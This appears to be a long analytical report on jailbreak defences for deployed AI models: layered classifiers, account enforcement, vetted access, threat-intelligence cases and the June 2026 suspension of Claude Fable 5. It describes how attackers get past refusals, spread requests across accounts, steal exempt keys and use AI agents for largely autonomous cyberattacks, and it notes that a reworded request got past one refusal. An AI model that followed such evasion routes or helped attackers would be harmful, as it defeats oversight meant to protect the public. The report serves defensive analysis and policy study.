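Timm and colleagues recommend much the same layers that Anthropic and OpenAI use, along with one that outsiders can't copy, in which the developer monitors the private reasoning a model produces before it answers. This reasoning may reveal that the model is about to comply, even when the final answer is disguised. Because users never see it, the developer doesn't have to train it to follow users' instructions about style or format, which may make it harder to manipulate.

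The standard should be achievable, since two companies' models already resisted everything in the test. However, Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards. Anthropic deployed such safeguards with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did so with ChatGPT agent that July. A company that starts now can copy the published designs, but it will still need time to test them with its own users and model.

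FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI services, or use it to decide which models to test most closely. If they do, developers will have a strong incentive to train their classifiers on these techniques. A model could then pass without being better at stopping new ones, just as the guard model Qwen3Guard did well on public prompts but badly on new ones. FAR.AI plans to revise the standard as attacks change, which would help if the revisions came often enough and included techniques that developers hadn't seen.

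### Switching to an easier model

An attacker who wants something Grok 4.5 can provide has no reason to spend $14,000, or a week of an expert's time, on jailbreaking GPT-5.6 Sol. Trying several companies' models carries some risk, because each failed attempt could alert someone. But when the easiest model costs $58 to jailbreak, an attacker may not need many attempts.

The loss from switching is harder to estimate because FAR.AI didn't measure how useful the jailbroken answers were, so its prices can't be adjusted for quality.

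Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, are the hardest alternative to deal with. According to the UK AI Security Institute, basic techniques cheaply remove their trained refusals, and whoever runs the model can turn off any monitoring. The original developer can't patch copies on other people's computers. A minimum standard for commercial services therefore doesn't address these models.

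The institute estimated in 2025 that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones in general ability. The four-month figure comes from standard benchmarks, and the eight-month figure, which the institute calls an upper bound, comes from the length of tasks that models can complete. In August 2026, F5 said the ability gap was narrowing while the security gap stayed the same.

This delay limits how long any company's safeguards can hold back someone who is willing to wait. If $T_{\text{protected}}$ is the time her project takes with the protected model, $G$ is the time until an equally able open model appears, and $T_{\text{open}}$ is the time the project takes with that model, she needs at most

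$$T = \min\left(T_{\text{protected}},\; G + T_{\text{open}}\right)$$

The novice in the earlier example needed about 33 days without obstacles, and between 170 and 330 days if a public jailbreak worked on only one day in five to ten. If she instead waited for an open model, she would finish about 155 days after the protected model's release with a four-month wait, or about 275 days after it with an eight-month wait. With the four-month wait, using the open model is faster than jailbreaking the protected one, and stronger safeguards wouldn't delay her any further.

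The calculation assumes that the general gap also applies to the skill she needs, which may not be true. Open models could lag further behind in laboratory work than in ordinary tests, and the institute's longer estimate suggests that they do worse on long projects. Developers might also remove dangerous material from the training data of open models. The institute cites early evidence that this can keep a model from learning harmful skills while preserving useful ones, but it isn't clear how well it would work in practice.

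A delay of several months can still give defenders valuable time to prepare before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. The institute calls this an "adaptation buffer". The delay helps most in computer security. OpenAI says its tests suggest that GPT-5.6 is better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them in real attacks, so defenders with early access could repair a lot of software before attackers get an equally good model. It also warns that this advantage may shrink. Four to eight months helps less in biology, because stockpiling a vaccine or rebuilding a disease-surveillance system usually takes longer than fixing a program.

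## Deployed systems: account enforcement, monitoring and restricted access

Most of the testers described so far had permission to attack, so they could fail repeatedly without losing access. A company might restrict or close an ordinary customer's account for doing the same. Account enforcement determines two terms in the cost formula, the number of bans $b$ and the cost $L$ of each new account. It can also shorten the time a jailbreak keeps working, because a company investigating a suspicious account may find the jailbreak in the logs.

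### From flagged messages to a banned account

A classifier that screens live messages has to decide almost at once. Offline classifiers read stored conversations later, so they can be larger and slower. They perform better than the live classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which describes the safeguards around Claude Opus 4. They also help Anthropic measure how often the live classifiers miss harmful content or block harmless requests.

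One flagged conversation is weak evidence against a customer, so a company has to combine several. In a simple scoring system, each flag multiplies the odds that an account belongs to an attacker:

$$O_n = O_0\, r^n$$

Here $O_0$ is the odds before any flags, $r$ is how many times more likely an attacker is than an ordinary user to trigger a flag, and $n$ is the number of flags. In an invented example where one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker and $r$ is 20, the chance that an account belongs to an attacker is 0.2% after one flag, 4% after two, 44% after three and 94% after four. A company that banned every account with three flags would ban more innocent users than attackers. At four flags, about one ban in 17 would be a mistake.

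The score rises quickly for an attacker who needs many tries or many answers, but someone who needs a single answer and gets it on the second try may never collect enough flags. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 risk report that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or months, which gives the company time to notice. A ban would come too late to stop someone who gets a detailed plan in one session and carries it out without further help, a possibility Anthropic admitted it couldn't rule out.

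An attacker can keep her score low by spreading her work over several accounts. Four accounts with one flag each look almost harmless, but if the company links them to one person, she has four flags. Shared payment cards, phone numbers or devices can reveal the link, and so can nearly identical prompts. Apps built on OpenAI's models create the opposite problem, because thousands of people may reach the model through one company's account. OpenAI lets these companies attach an identifier to each user's requests, so it can act against one person without cutting off the whole app.

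OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes what happens when an account crosses a risk threshold. An automated system reviews the account in more depth, and sometimes a person does too. OpenAI may act even on requests that have legitimate uses if it sees signs of malicious intent or a pattern of escalation, such as repeated attempts to chain several software flaws into one attack. In addition to the stricter filters and bans described earlier, OpenAI may invite the user to apply for vetted access, which gives genuine security researchers an alternative to losing the service.

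The multiplication in the scoring formula is wrong for such a researcher because it treats each flag as fresh evidence. A toxicologist triggers the classifier for the same innocent reason every day, so her fourth flag adds no evidence beyond the first. A reviewer who reads her conversations may see this, and she can explain it herself in an appeal. But an attacker can also claim to be a toxicologist, so an appeal helps most when the company can check her employer or published work.

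### Anthropic's protections since May 2025

Anthropic's policy on dangerous capabilities sets out levels of protection that become stricter as models become more capable. AI Safety Level 3 applies to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it hadn't established that the model could do this but could no longer rule it out, so it applied Level 3 as a precaution. The first classifiers covered only biological weapons.

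Anthropic uses classifiers to make universal jailbreaks harder to find. Offline monitoring, a bug bounty and outside firms that watch forums and black markets detect jailbreaks that people find anyway. Anthropic then retrains the classifiers on what it has learned.

In May 2025, Anthropic called offline monitoring an important backstop, but in February 2026 it said that it had given this measure less emphasis because the results weren't "actionable enough to prioritize". This is unusual evidence, since companies seldom report that one of their own safeguards has disappointed them. It suggests that searching old conversations for biological jailbreaks added little to the other ways of finding them. Anthropic still lists offline monitoring among Claude Fable 5's protections against hacking. Hacking attempts are probably far more common than attempts to make a biological weapon, so reviewers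 have more to find.

The February report also gives a first result for Anthropic's forecast that highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreaks would be available on at most one day in five to ten. The company had not become aware of any in the nine months since the classifiers' launch. "Publicly known" means that an internet search for terms like "jailbreak" would readily find it. The outside firms hadn't found any in private forums either, but Anthropic notes that they may not have gotten into the right forums.

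Patching, however, took longer than Anthropic had hoped. Bounty hunters and other testers found jailbreaks privately, and Anthropic was still fixing the most recent one. In the earlier formula for the share of days on which a jailbreak works, the repair time $r$ was too long, and the share was low only because public jailbreaks were so rare, which may not last. Three months later, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* reported the attack on Anthropic's deployed biology classifier.

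Automated search could also make jailbreaks more common. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in its public safety roadmap that it had compared an automated red-teaming system with the people in its biology bounties. Both attacked three generations of classifiers with the same eight questions. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations, and it took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months. Anthropic can use this system to find weaknesses before attackers do, but the result also suggests that an attacker with similar software could cut $F$, the cost of finding a first jailbreak, to a day or two of computing. An outsider would have to send the queries through accounts that Anthropic can monitor and ban, so as search gets cheaper, the attacker's total cost depends more on account enforcement.

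### OpenAI's protections for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI mainly strengthened the safeguards around the model, including the activation classifiers that can pause an answer. It has published separate figures for how often its monitoring catches the user's request and how often it catches the model's answer. If the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it, the figures show how much the two checks overlap:

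| Subject | Missed in the request | Missed in the answer | Missed in both | Missed in both if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 5.2% | 1.3% |
| Hacking | 25.1% | 20.2% | 19.4% | 5.1% |

The correlation between checks on the request and checks on the answer is about 0.4 for biology and 0.8 for hacking. In hacking, checking the request as well as the answer catches less than one extra case in a hundred. This is unsurprising because the same monitoring system judges both, and a user who discusses a program in ordinary technical language will probably get an answer in similar language. The test cases were unusually difficult, so the miss rates would be lower in normal use, but the overlap is a good reason to add a different kind of safeguard.

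For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI therefore had reason to work on both the model itself and risky accounts, and it did. Without its classifiers, Astra refused 91.5% of the prompts in OpenAI's own cyber jailbreak tests, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol was bound to do badly, because OpenAI's automated attackers wrote the prompts specifically to get past earlier GPT models. This is clearest in biology, where Sol refused 5.8% of one set of high-risk requests and Astra refused 97.3%. Sol certainly doesn't answer 94% of dangerous biology requests in ordinary use.

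The comparison still has some value because half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to train Astra, so the improvement isn't only memorisation. But the improvement is smaller than it looks against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. A second OpenAI test accounts for repeated attempts by letting attackers adapt over a conversation and counting the model as successful only if it resists every attempt within a fixed budget. Astra beat earlier models on that test too, against attackers quite unlike those in its training.

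For accounts it considers higher-risk, OpenAI switches on a second, more cautious boundary trained into Astra, under which the model refuses most requests with both defensive and offensive uses. OpenAI has also given its monitors more context for these users, including context from other conversations, because a person can combine harmless-looking steps from several sessions, products and accounts into an attack that a monitor reading one conversation at a time would miss. This approach spares most users the stricter treatment, but it depends on OpenAI having already noticed the account.

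OpenAI also tested the model and its safeguards together. Its automated searches found some new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company says it has dealt with them. One part of this work used about 200,000 GPU hours. Four private testing firms, which could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them, found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria. To qualify, a jailbreak had to unlock forbidden help and leave the model able to do the work, so weaker jailbreaks may well exist.

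SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested the safeguarded versions of Astra and Sol on a mixture of harmful and harmless biology requests. Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. It also refused or failed to answer 4.7% of the harmless requests, compared with 1% for Sol. These are the most useful figures for the two systems as customers use them, because an outside organisation chose the questions.

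### Vetted users and stricter public filters

A company can afford strict filters for the public if people with a good reason can apply for looser ones. OpenAI's programme for computer security is called Daybreak. Individuals verify their identity, organisations apply for their teams, and members must turn on extra account security to use the main tier, Daybreak Blue. OpenAI measured how many security tasks each model completed with and without this access:

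| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | GPT-6 Astra, standard | GPT-6 Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a small program that proves a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Simulating an attack to test a system's defences | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

Without Daybreak, the public filters block almost all of this work. Security teams do it every day because they have to know whether a flaw is exploitable before deciding how urgently to fix it. With no vetted tier, OpenAI would have to choose between losing these customers and loosening the filters for everyone. Vetted users still face limits and monitoring. In a separate test of advanced hacking, Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of requests.

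OpenAI runs a similar programme for biology, open only to organisations. Anthropic gives vetted biology customers exemptions from its classifiers. In February 2026, these included up to 10,000 for one large life-sciences company and a few hundred for other users. Since November 2025, Anthropic has exempted only the employees who need it at large organisations, rather than the whole organisation. Its Claude Gov, which runs on isolated government networks, doesn't require the classifiers, but its users need a US security clearance.

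Each exemption is a way round the classifiers that needs no jailbreak. An attacker could steal an exempt employee's login, or already work for an exempt organisation. OpenAI includes compromised trusted accounts in its list of threats, and Anthropic pays outside firms to look for stolen keys from exempt organisations on black markets. (An API key is a long password that lets software use an account.)

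Companies can also lose sight of exemptions they create. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports Anthropic's disclosure that, from May 2025 to April 2026, its biology classifiers didn't run on the platforms where outside contractors give feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access, and the traffic came to around 133 million exchanges. The exemption figures Anthropic published in February can't have included these people, who outnumbered the vetted biology customers by almost five to one. The contractors weren't anonymous members of the public, and most presumably had no interest in weapons. But hours spent attacking the classifiers don't show how secure the model is where the classifiers aren't running.

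### What threat reports show

Anthropic's threat intelligence team investigates suspicious accounts, tries to identify the people behind them, bans the accounts and shares what it learns. Its leads come from detection tools, the enforcement team, outside partners and public sources, according to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, so some cases start with a tip rather than a classifier.

Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users now stood out by how well they organised AI systems to carry out a series of steps, rather than by their technical skill, and it adjusted its classifiers to look for this. Such behaviour would be hard to detect with a filter that judges each message separately.

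The best-known case is an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which a group it suspected of working for a state used Claude to carry out cyber attacks with a high degree of autonomy. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 this method had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. Anyone can now download software that does much of the work of organising such attacks.

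The September report covers operations that Anthropic stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, a group whose methods resembled Russian state espionage planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organisations, many of them Ukrainian. It had set up AI agents to test its malware against security products and rebuild any that was detected. Anthropic banned accounts and shared information with the authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate.

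In another case, criminals obtained an AI key belonging to one of their victims and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Two break-ins by the same network took only hours. In one, the criminals stole data in bulk a few hours after first gaining access, and in the other they went from one stolen login token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A ban after a week would have protected later victims but come too late for the first.

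Only one case in the September report involved Anthropic's most capable models, an attempt to copy a model by training another on its answers. The stronger safeguards around Claude Fable 5 and the Mythos models may have kept attackers away. But Fable 5 came out only in June 2026, near the end of the period the report covers, and the older models were evidently good enough for these attackers. Some attackers may also have used the newer models without being noticed.

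The reports cover only misuse that Anthropic found, and the company chose the cases because they were notable, so they aren't a typical sample. A rise in bans could mean more attackers or better detection, and a fall could mean that enforcement had deterred attackers or that they had learned to avoid detection.

A company could estimate what it misses by comparing two ways of finding attackers. Biologists count fish in a lake like this, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If automated tools find $n_1$ accounts, outside tips lead to $n_2$, and $m$ accounts appear in both groups, the total number is roughly

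$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

Suppose the tools find 600 accounts, tips lead to 300, and 200 appear in both. The estimated total is then 900 attacker accounts, of which the company has found 700 and missed 200. The true total is probably higher, because a careful attacker is likely to escape both methods. Anthropic found its 832 accounts through automated safeguards and investigations. If it published how many came from each method and how many from both, outsiders could make a first estimate of how many it missed.

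### New accounts, stolen accounts and other services

A banned attacker can steal an account instead of opening a new one. The stolen account comes with its owner's good record, which helps the attacker if the company considers it. In the invented example, suppose that long-standing business accounts are 100 times less likely than others to belong to an attacker. After four flags, the chance that an attacker is using the account is then 14% instead of 94%, and a fifth flag raises it to only 76%. Any ban also falls on the account's owner.

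Attackers can divide work between companies too. Someone might ask one company's model about a program's weaknesses, another's about how to test them, and use a downloaded model for anything that both refuse. No company then sees enough to become suspicious. Sharing information helps with known attackers, but sharing every mildly suspicious conversation would expose the private conversations of many innocent customers. An attacker whose software can switch between models also loses little when one company bans her, so enforcement gets harder as ready-made attack software spreads.

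Privacy also limits what a single company can do. Looking for patterns across months of conversations requires storing them, and some business customers have an agreement that the provider will keep no record of their requests. OpenAI tells developers that vetted access doesn't automatically come with such an agreement, which seems fair because vetted users get the riskiest help. In March 2026, Anthropic completed an internal study of how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards, and it is now changing its practices for some future models. Longer storage would make slow, scattered attacks easier to find. It would also mean keeping more sensitive conversations that thieves could steal and courts could demand, nearly all of them from people who have done nothing wrong.

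OpenAI expanded vetted access partly because its systems may flag valuable defensive work. Vetted access helps a company's security team more than it helps a student, a hobbyist who maintains free software, or a researcher in a country where OpenAI restricts access. There seem to be no published figures for how many researchers the companies have wrongly banned.

There also seems to be no independent evidence that bans raise an attacker's costs. Bans probably matter least to an attacker who can buy stolen keys in bulk. Clymer and colleagues propose having a separate team try to get new accounts despite the checks, which would measure the effect of bans directly. Another measure is the black-market price of a working key, which is a fair estimate of $L$. Anthropic already pays firms to watch that market for stolen keys. If the price rose after a wave of bans, enforcement would be working,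 but if it stayed at a few dollars, a ban would hardly affect an attacker.

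## Case report: the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

On 12 June 2026, three days after launching Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suspended access for every customer because the US government had learned of a jailbreak and restricted the model's export. Fable 5 stayed offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had designed its safeguards expecting people to find jailbreaks, but the government treated this one as an emergency.

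### A launch with a wide safety margin

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive computer security. Less than three months earlier, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards good enough for a model this capable. In the month before the launch, it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards. It also began keeping customers' Fable data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks.

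According to Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026), Anthropic said that in early data, at least 95% of sessions never fell back on the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 after a blocked request.

Anthropic sorts computer-security requests into four groups. It wants the classifiers to block all prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a power grid. It also wants them to block high-risk work that both professionals and criminals do, such as breaking into a system, until it can better check who is asking. It wants to allow low-risk work, such as finding flaws that other tools already find, but still blocks a large fraction of it. It doesn't aim to block everyday work such as debugging, though the classifiers sometimes do.

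The safety margin consists of blocked requests that are probably harmless. As an invented example, suppose a perfect judge could score every request from 0 for harmless to 100 for catastrophic, and that real danger begins at 70. A developer that blocks everything above 45 has a margin of 25 points. If a disguise makes any request look 20 points safer than it is, requests that really score up to 65 can get through, but those aren't dangerous. With no margin and a threshold of 70, requests that score up to 90 could get through. The margin makes the disguise much less useful, even though the disguise still works.

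Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it gets answers only to requests in the margin, or sometimes to ambiguous ones just beyond it. Narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks get dangerous help. In the example, a disguise worth 40 points would be harmful because it would let through requests that score up to 85. It would be narrow if it worked on one kind of task and universal if it worked on most.

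A wide margin also causes confusion. Because Fable 5 blocks so much harmless work, people can get past its safeguards without getting anything dangerous. A wider margin will lead to more reports of these minor jailbreaks, and someone who hears only that a user got past the safeguards can't tell whether the jailbreak was minor or serious.

### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Katie Moussouris, who helped create Microsoft's and the Pentagon's first bug bounties, read their paper at Anthropic's request and described it in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused their direct request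 but accepted a reworded one. The researchers then needed several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair worked.

Amazon raised its concerns with US officials. Accounts differ on what happened next, on Friday 12 June. An administration official told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026) that officials spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models, citing a "national security threat" without giving further details.

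At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, access to either model without a licence. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

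### The government's concern

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. He didn't describe the jailbreak. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports another worry, a suspicion that a group linked to China had already accessed Mythos 5. If that suspicion was an important reason for the order, a better classifier on Fable 5 could have addressed only part of the problem, since anyone with access to Mythos 5 already had a model with fewer safeguards.

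Lutnick's legal basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department control exports of emerging technologies. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. Other experts doubted that the law covers a model that customers use remotely without receiving a copy.

### Anthropic's objection and its critics

That evening, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic argued that a narrow potential jailbreak shouldn't lead to the recall of a commercial model. The company wrote that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants it to do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

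Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon's researchers. Several found the same vulnerabilities, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models that Anthropic tried on the exploit demonstration could produce it, including its small model Claude Haiku 4.5.

These tests are good evidence that an attacker could have got elsewhere whatever Amazon's researchers got from Fable 5, but weaker evidence about what else the same jailbreak could do. If less capable models could also find these flaws, the flaws were fairly easy, and a request that gets Fable 5 to look for easy flaws might also get it to look for hard ones. Anthropic says the technique exposed no ability unique to its Mythos-level models, but neither its account nor Moussouris's describes a test on harder code.

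Moussouris objected to fixing the behaviour at all. She argued that defenders need a model that can find a flaw, repair it and test the repair, and that any attempt to remove that ability would make the model worse at defence. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the bypass easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised an open letter against the order that nearly 150 security leaders signed, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Moussouris wrote that the colleagues who signed with her hadn't read Amazon's paper. The letter is therefore better evidence of how much professionals value such tools than of how serious the jailbreak was.

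Administration officials dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat", which doesn't answer her technical argument. She serves on a Commerce Department advisory committee. But Anthropic chose her as its reviewer, and Amazon's paper would be much easier to judge if more outsiders had read it.

According to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, said on X that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A White House official told Axios that "our hands were tied" (*They screwed us*, 2026).

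Anthropic had earlier found that it could build and test a new classifier within a few hours, but that deploying one sometimes took days. If it really had 90 minutes to meet the demand for a fix, it could only refuse or switch the model off.

Some critics of the order also criticised Anthropic. The blogger thezvi argued in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there had been no jailbreak, but that Anthropic should have taken Fable 5 down anyway. These views are compatible, since a company can think a warning is mistaken and still withdraw a model for a few days while both sides look at the evidence. Whether there was a jailbreak depends partly on the definition. By the usual definition there was one, because Amazon's researchers got help that Anthropic had meant to block, though by Anthropic's account it was minor.

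### The patch, the testers and the return

Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier to block the behaviour Amazon's researchers had found. Anthropic says the classifier stops over 99% of attempts. At that rate, someone who repeated the technique unchanged would need more than 100 tries on average to succeed once, if the attempts were independent. Anthropic also says the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker.

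The patch widened the safety margin in practice, though Anthropic's announcement doesn't include a figure for the increase in wrongly blocked coding requests. Moussouris argued in July that the returned model still slowed down defenders. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), an article in the computer security newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a smaller annoyance. When its author asked Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks, a classifier switched the conversation to Opus 4.8.

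Anthropic can also narrow the margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that the company adjusted its biology classifier to block many fewer harmless requests than at launch. Anthropic also adjusted its safeguards when it released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, examined both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber says CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic does not claim this. If Anthropic's account is accurate, testers in Lutnick's own department thought highly of the safeguards Fable 5 had when he restricted it. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government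 had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it.

On 26 June, the government let a group of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DW, he said that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, to cooperate with the government on protocols for present and future models, and to report malicious activity. He also reserved the right to reimpose the controls. Anthropic separately promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that officials can test both before a wide release.

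### Pliny's disputed claims

Pliny the Liberator, the pseudonymous jailbreaker whose screenshots Anthropic dismissed, also claimed a jailbreak that June, in addition to Amazon's report. He said he had got Fable 5 to help with hacking and chemistry. According to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026), the most serious claim was that the model had given guidance on exploiting low-level software flaws. Pliny also published what he said were the model's standing instructions, though Anthropic hadn't confirmed they were genuine.

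The claims remain disputed. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that its classifiers work separately from the model, so talking the model out of a refusal doesn't disable them. That description is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the classifiers caught everything in this case. Anthropic could settle the question by checking its logs for the published answers, and outsiders could then judge the result if Pliny let the company release the exchanges with the dangerous details removed.

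### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Officials and Anthropic had no agreed measure of how bad a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, the company published an early draft of one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Evaluators score a jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
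| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attacker needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | It is already public |

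The evaluators add up the scores and convert the total into one of five levels, from CJS-0 (none) to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

Evaluators may not lower the calculated level, but they may raise it, for instance if the developer has no quick way to fix the jailbreak or if an attacker could combine it with another known weakness. This prevents a company from arguing for a lower level afterwards, but the company can still influence the result when it decides which existing tools count in the comparison for capability gain.

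That comparison changes over time, which is why the Log4Shell jailbreak would rate zero today. By the same reasoning, Amazon's jailbreak would probably rate CJS-0, since Anthropic found that much weaker models could produce the same results. The rule is sensible for deciding what to fix first, but it also means that a poorly protected rival model can lower a jailbreak's rating.

In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) support a shared scale but object to companies grading jailbreaks of their own products, because admitting a serious one damages a company's reputation. They propose an independent clearinghouse that would accept reports, grade them, notify every affected company and publish statistics on how long fixes take. Gleave is chief executive of FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and he writes that these developers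 often dispute the severity of its findings.

Resilient Cyber treats the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, as a warning for the draft jailbreak scale. Organisations used CVSS ratings for years to decide what to fix first, but the article cites research that found this no better than choosing flaws at random. The ratings left out whether anyone was exploiting a flaw and what the affected system did. The draft scale has a similar gap because its four axes don't distinguish a jailbroken customer-service chatbot from a jailbroken model that controls a company's servers, which is much more dangerous. The article's author helped found a competing scale at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software-security guidance, and so has some stake in the argument.

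Barton-Cooper and Gleave were still urging other developers to join the work on the scale in August. By then, other reporting systems had begun to appear. In July, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, the centre that has coordinated fixes for software vulnerabilities since 1988. That month the White House also launched a federal clearinghouse to check reported software vulnerabilities and decide which need fixing first. Axios had expected it to handle reports of jailbreaks too.

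### Why GPT-5.6 Sol met no similar order

The government's treatment of GPT-5.6 Sol seems harder to explain. The UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks of Sol in every round of testing before its launch, whereas Amazon had reported a narrow jailbreak of Fable 5. Yet OpenAI launched Sol on 9 July without an order like the one that led to Fable 5's suspension.

The timing probably explains much of the difference. OpenAI learned of the institute's jailbreaks before the general release. It had also delayed the wider rollout at the US government's request, according to Republic World's *US Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic's Most Advanced AI Models*. The government therefore had no need to order a delay. By contrast, officials learned of the Fable 5 jailbreak when the model was already on sale, and by their account Anthropic refused to withdraw it.

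Politics may also have influenced the June order. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. A White House official told Axios that this dispute had nothing to do with the order. The evidence isn't good enough to test that denial, but severity alone can't explain why the government restricted Fable 5 and not Sol.

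The order also left models on sale that were easier to jailbreak. Gleave said in Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) that "you're only as safe as the least safe model on the market". In FAR.AI's own tests that summer, Grok 4.5 was far easier to jailbreak than Fable 5.

### Patching speed and rules that assume perfect safeguards

The patch took at most the 18 days between the order and its withdrawal, a period that also included the talks and the government's review. Anthropic's earlier experiments suggest that the classifier itself needed much less time. The case was also easy because the company had a detailed report of one technique and help from the people who had found it. It would have neither if an attacker kept a universal jailbreak secret. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic now promises to begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it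 confirms the severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

Switching the model off took less than five hours. A shutdown works against any jailbreak, including one that nobody understands yet, but it also cuts off legitimate users. Here, those included the Glasswing partners who were using Mythos 5 to find flaws before attackers did, some of whom waited two weeks to regain access.

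Resilient Cyber reports that in the same month Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt. The institute, like CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department. The proof doesn't show how hard any particular jailbreak is to find or how much harm it could do. But if it is right, a rule requiring companies to withdraw any model that somebody jailbreaks would eventually remove every useful model.

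Anthropic's warning that all releases would stop depends on reading one emergency order as a general standard. The government never announced such a standard, or an alternative to it. Lutnick's conditions require Anthropic to cooperate and report, but the published accounts mention no severity threshold for another suspension and no period for Anthropic to patch a jailbreak first.
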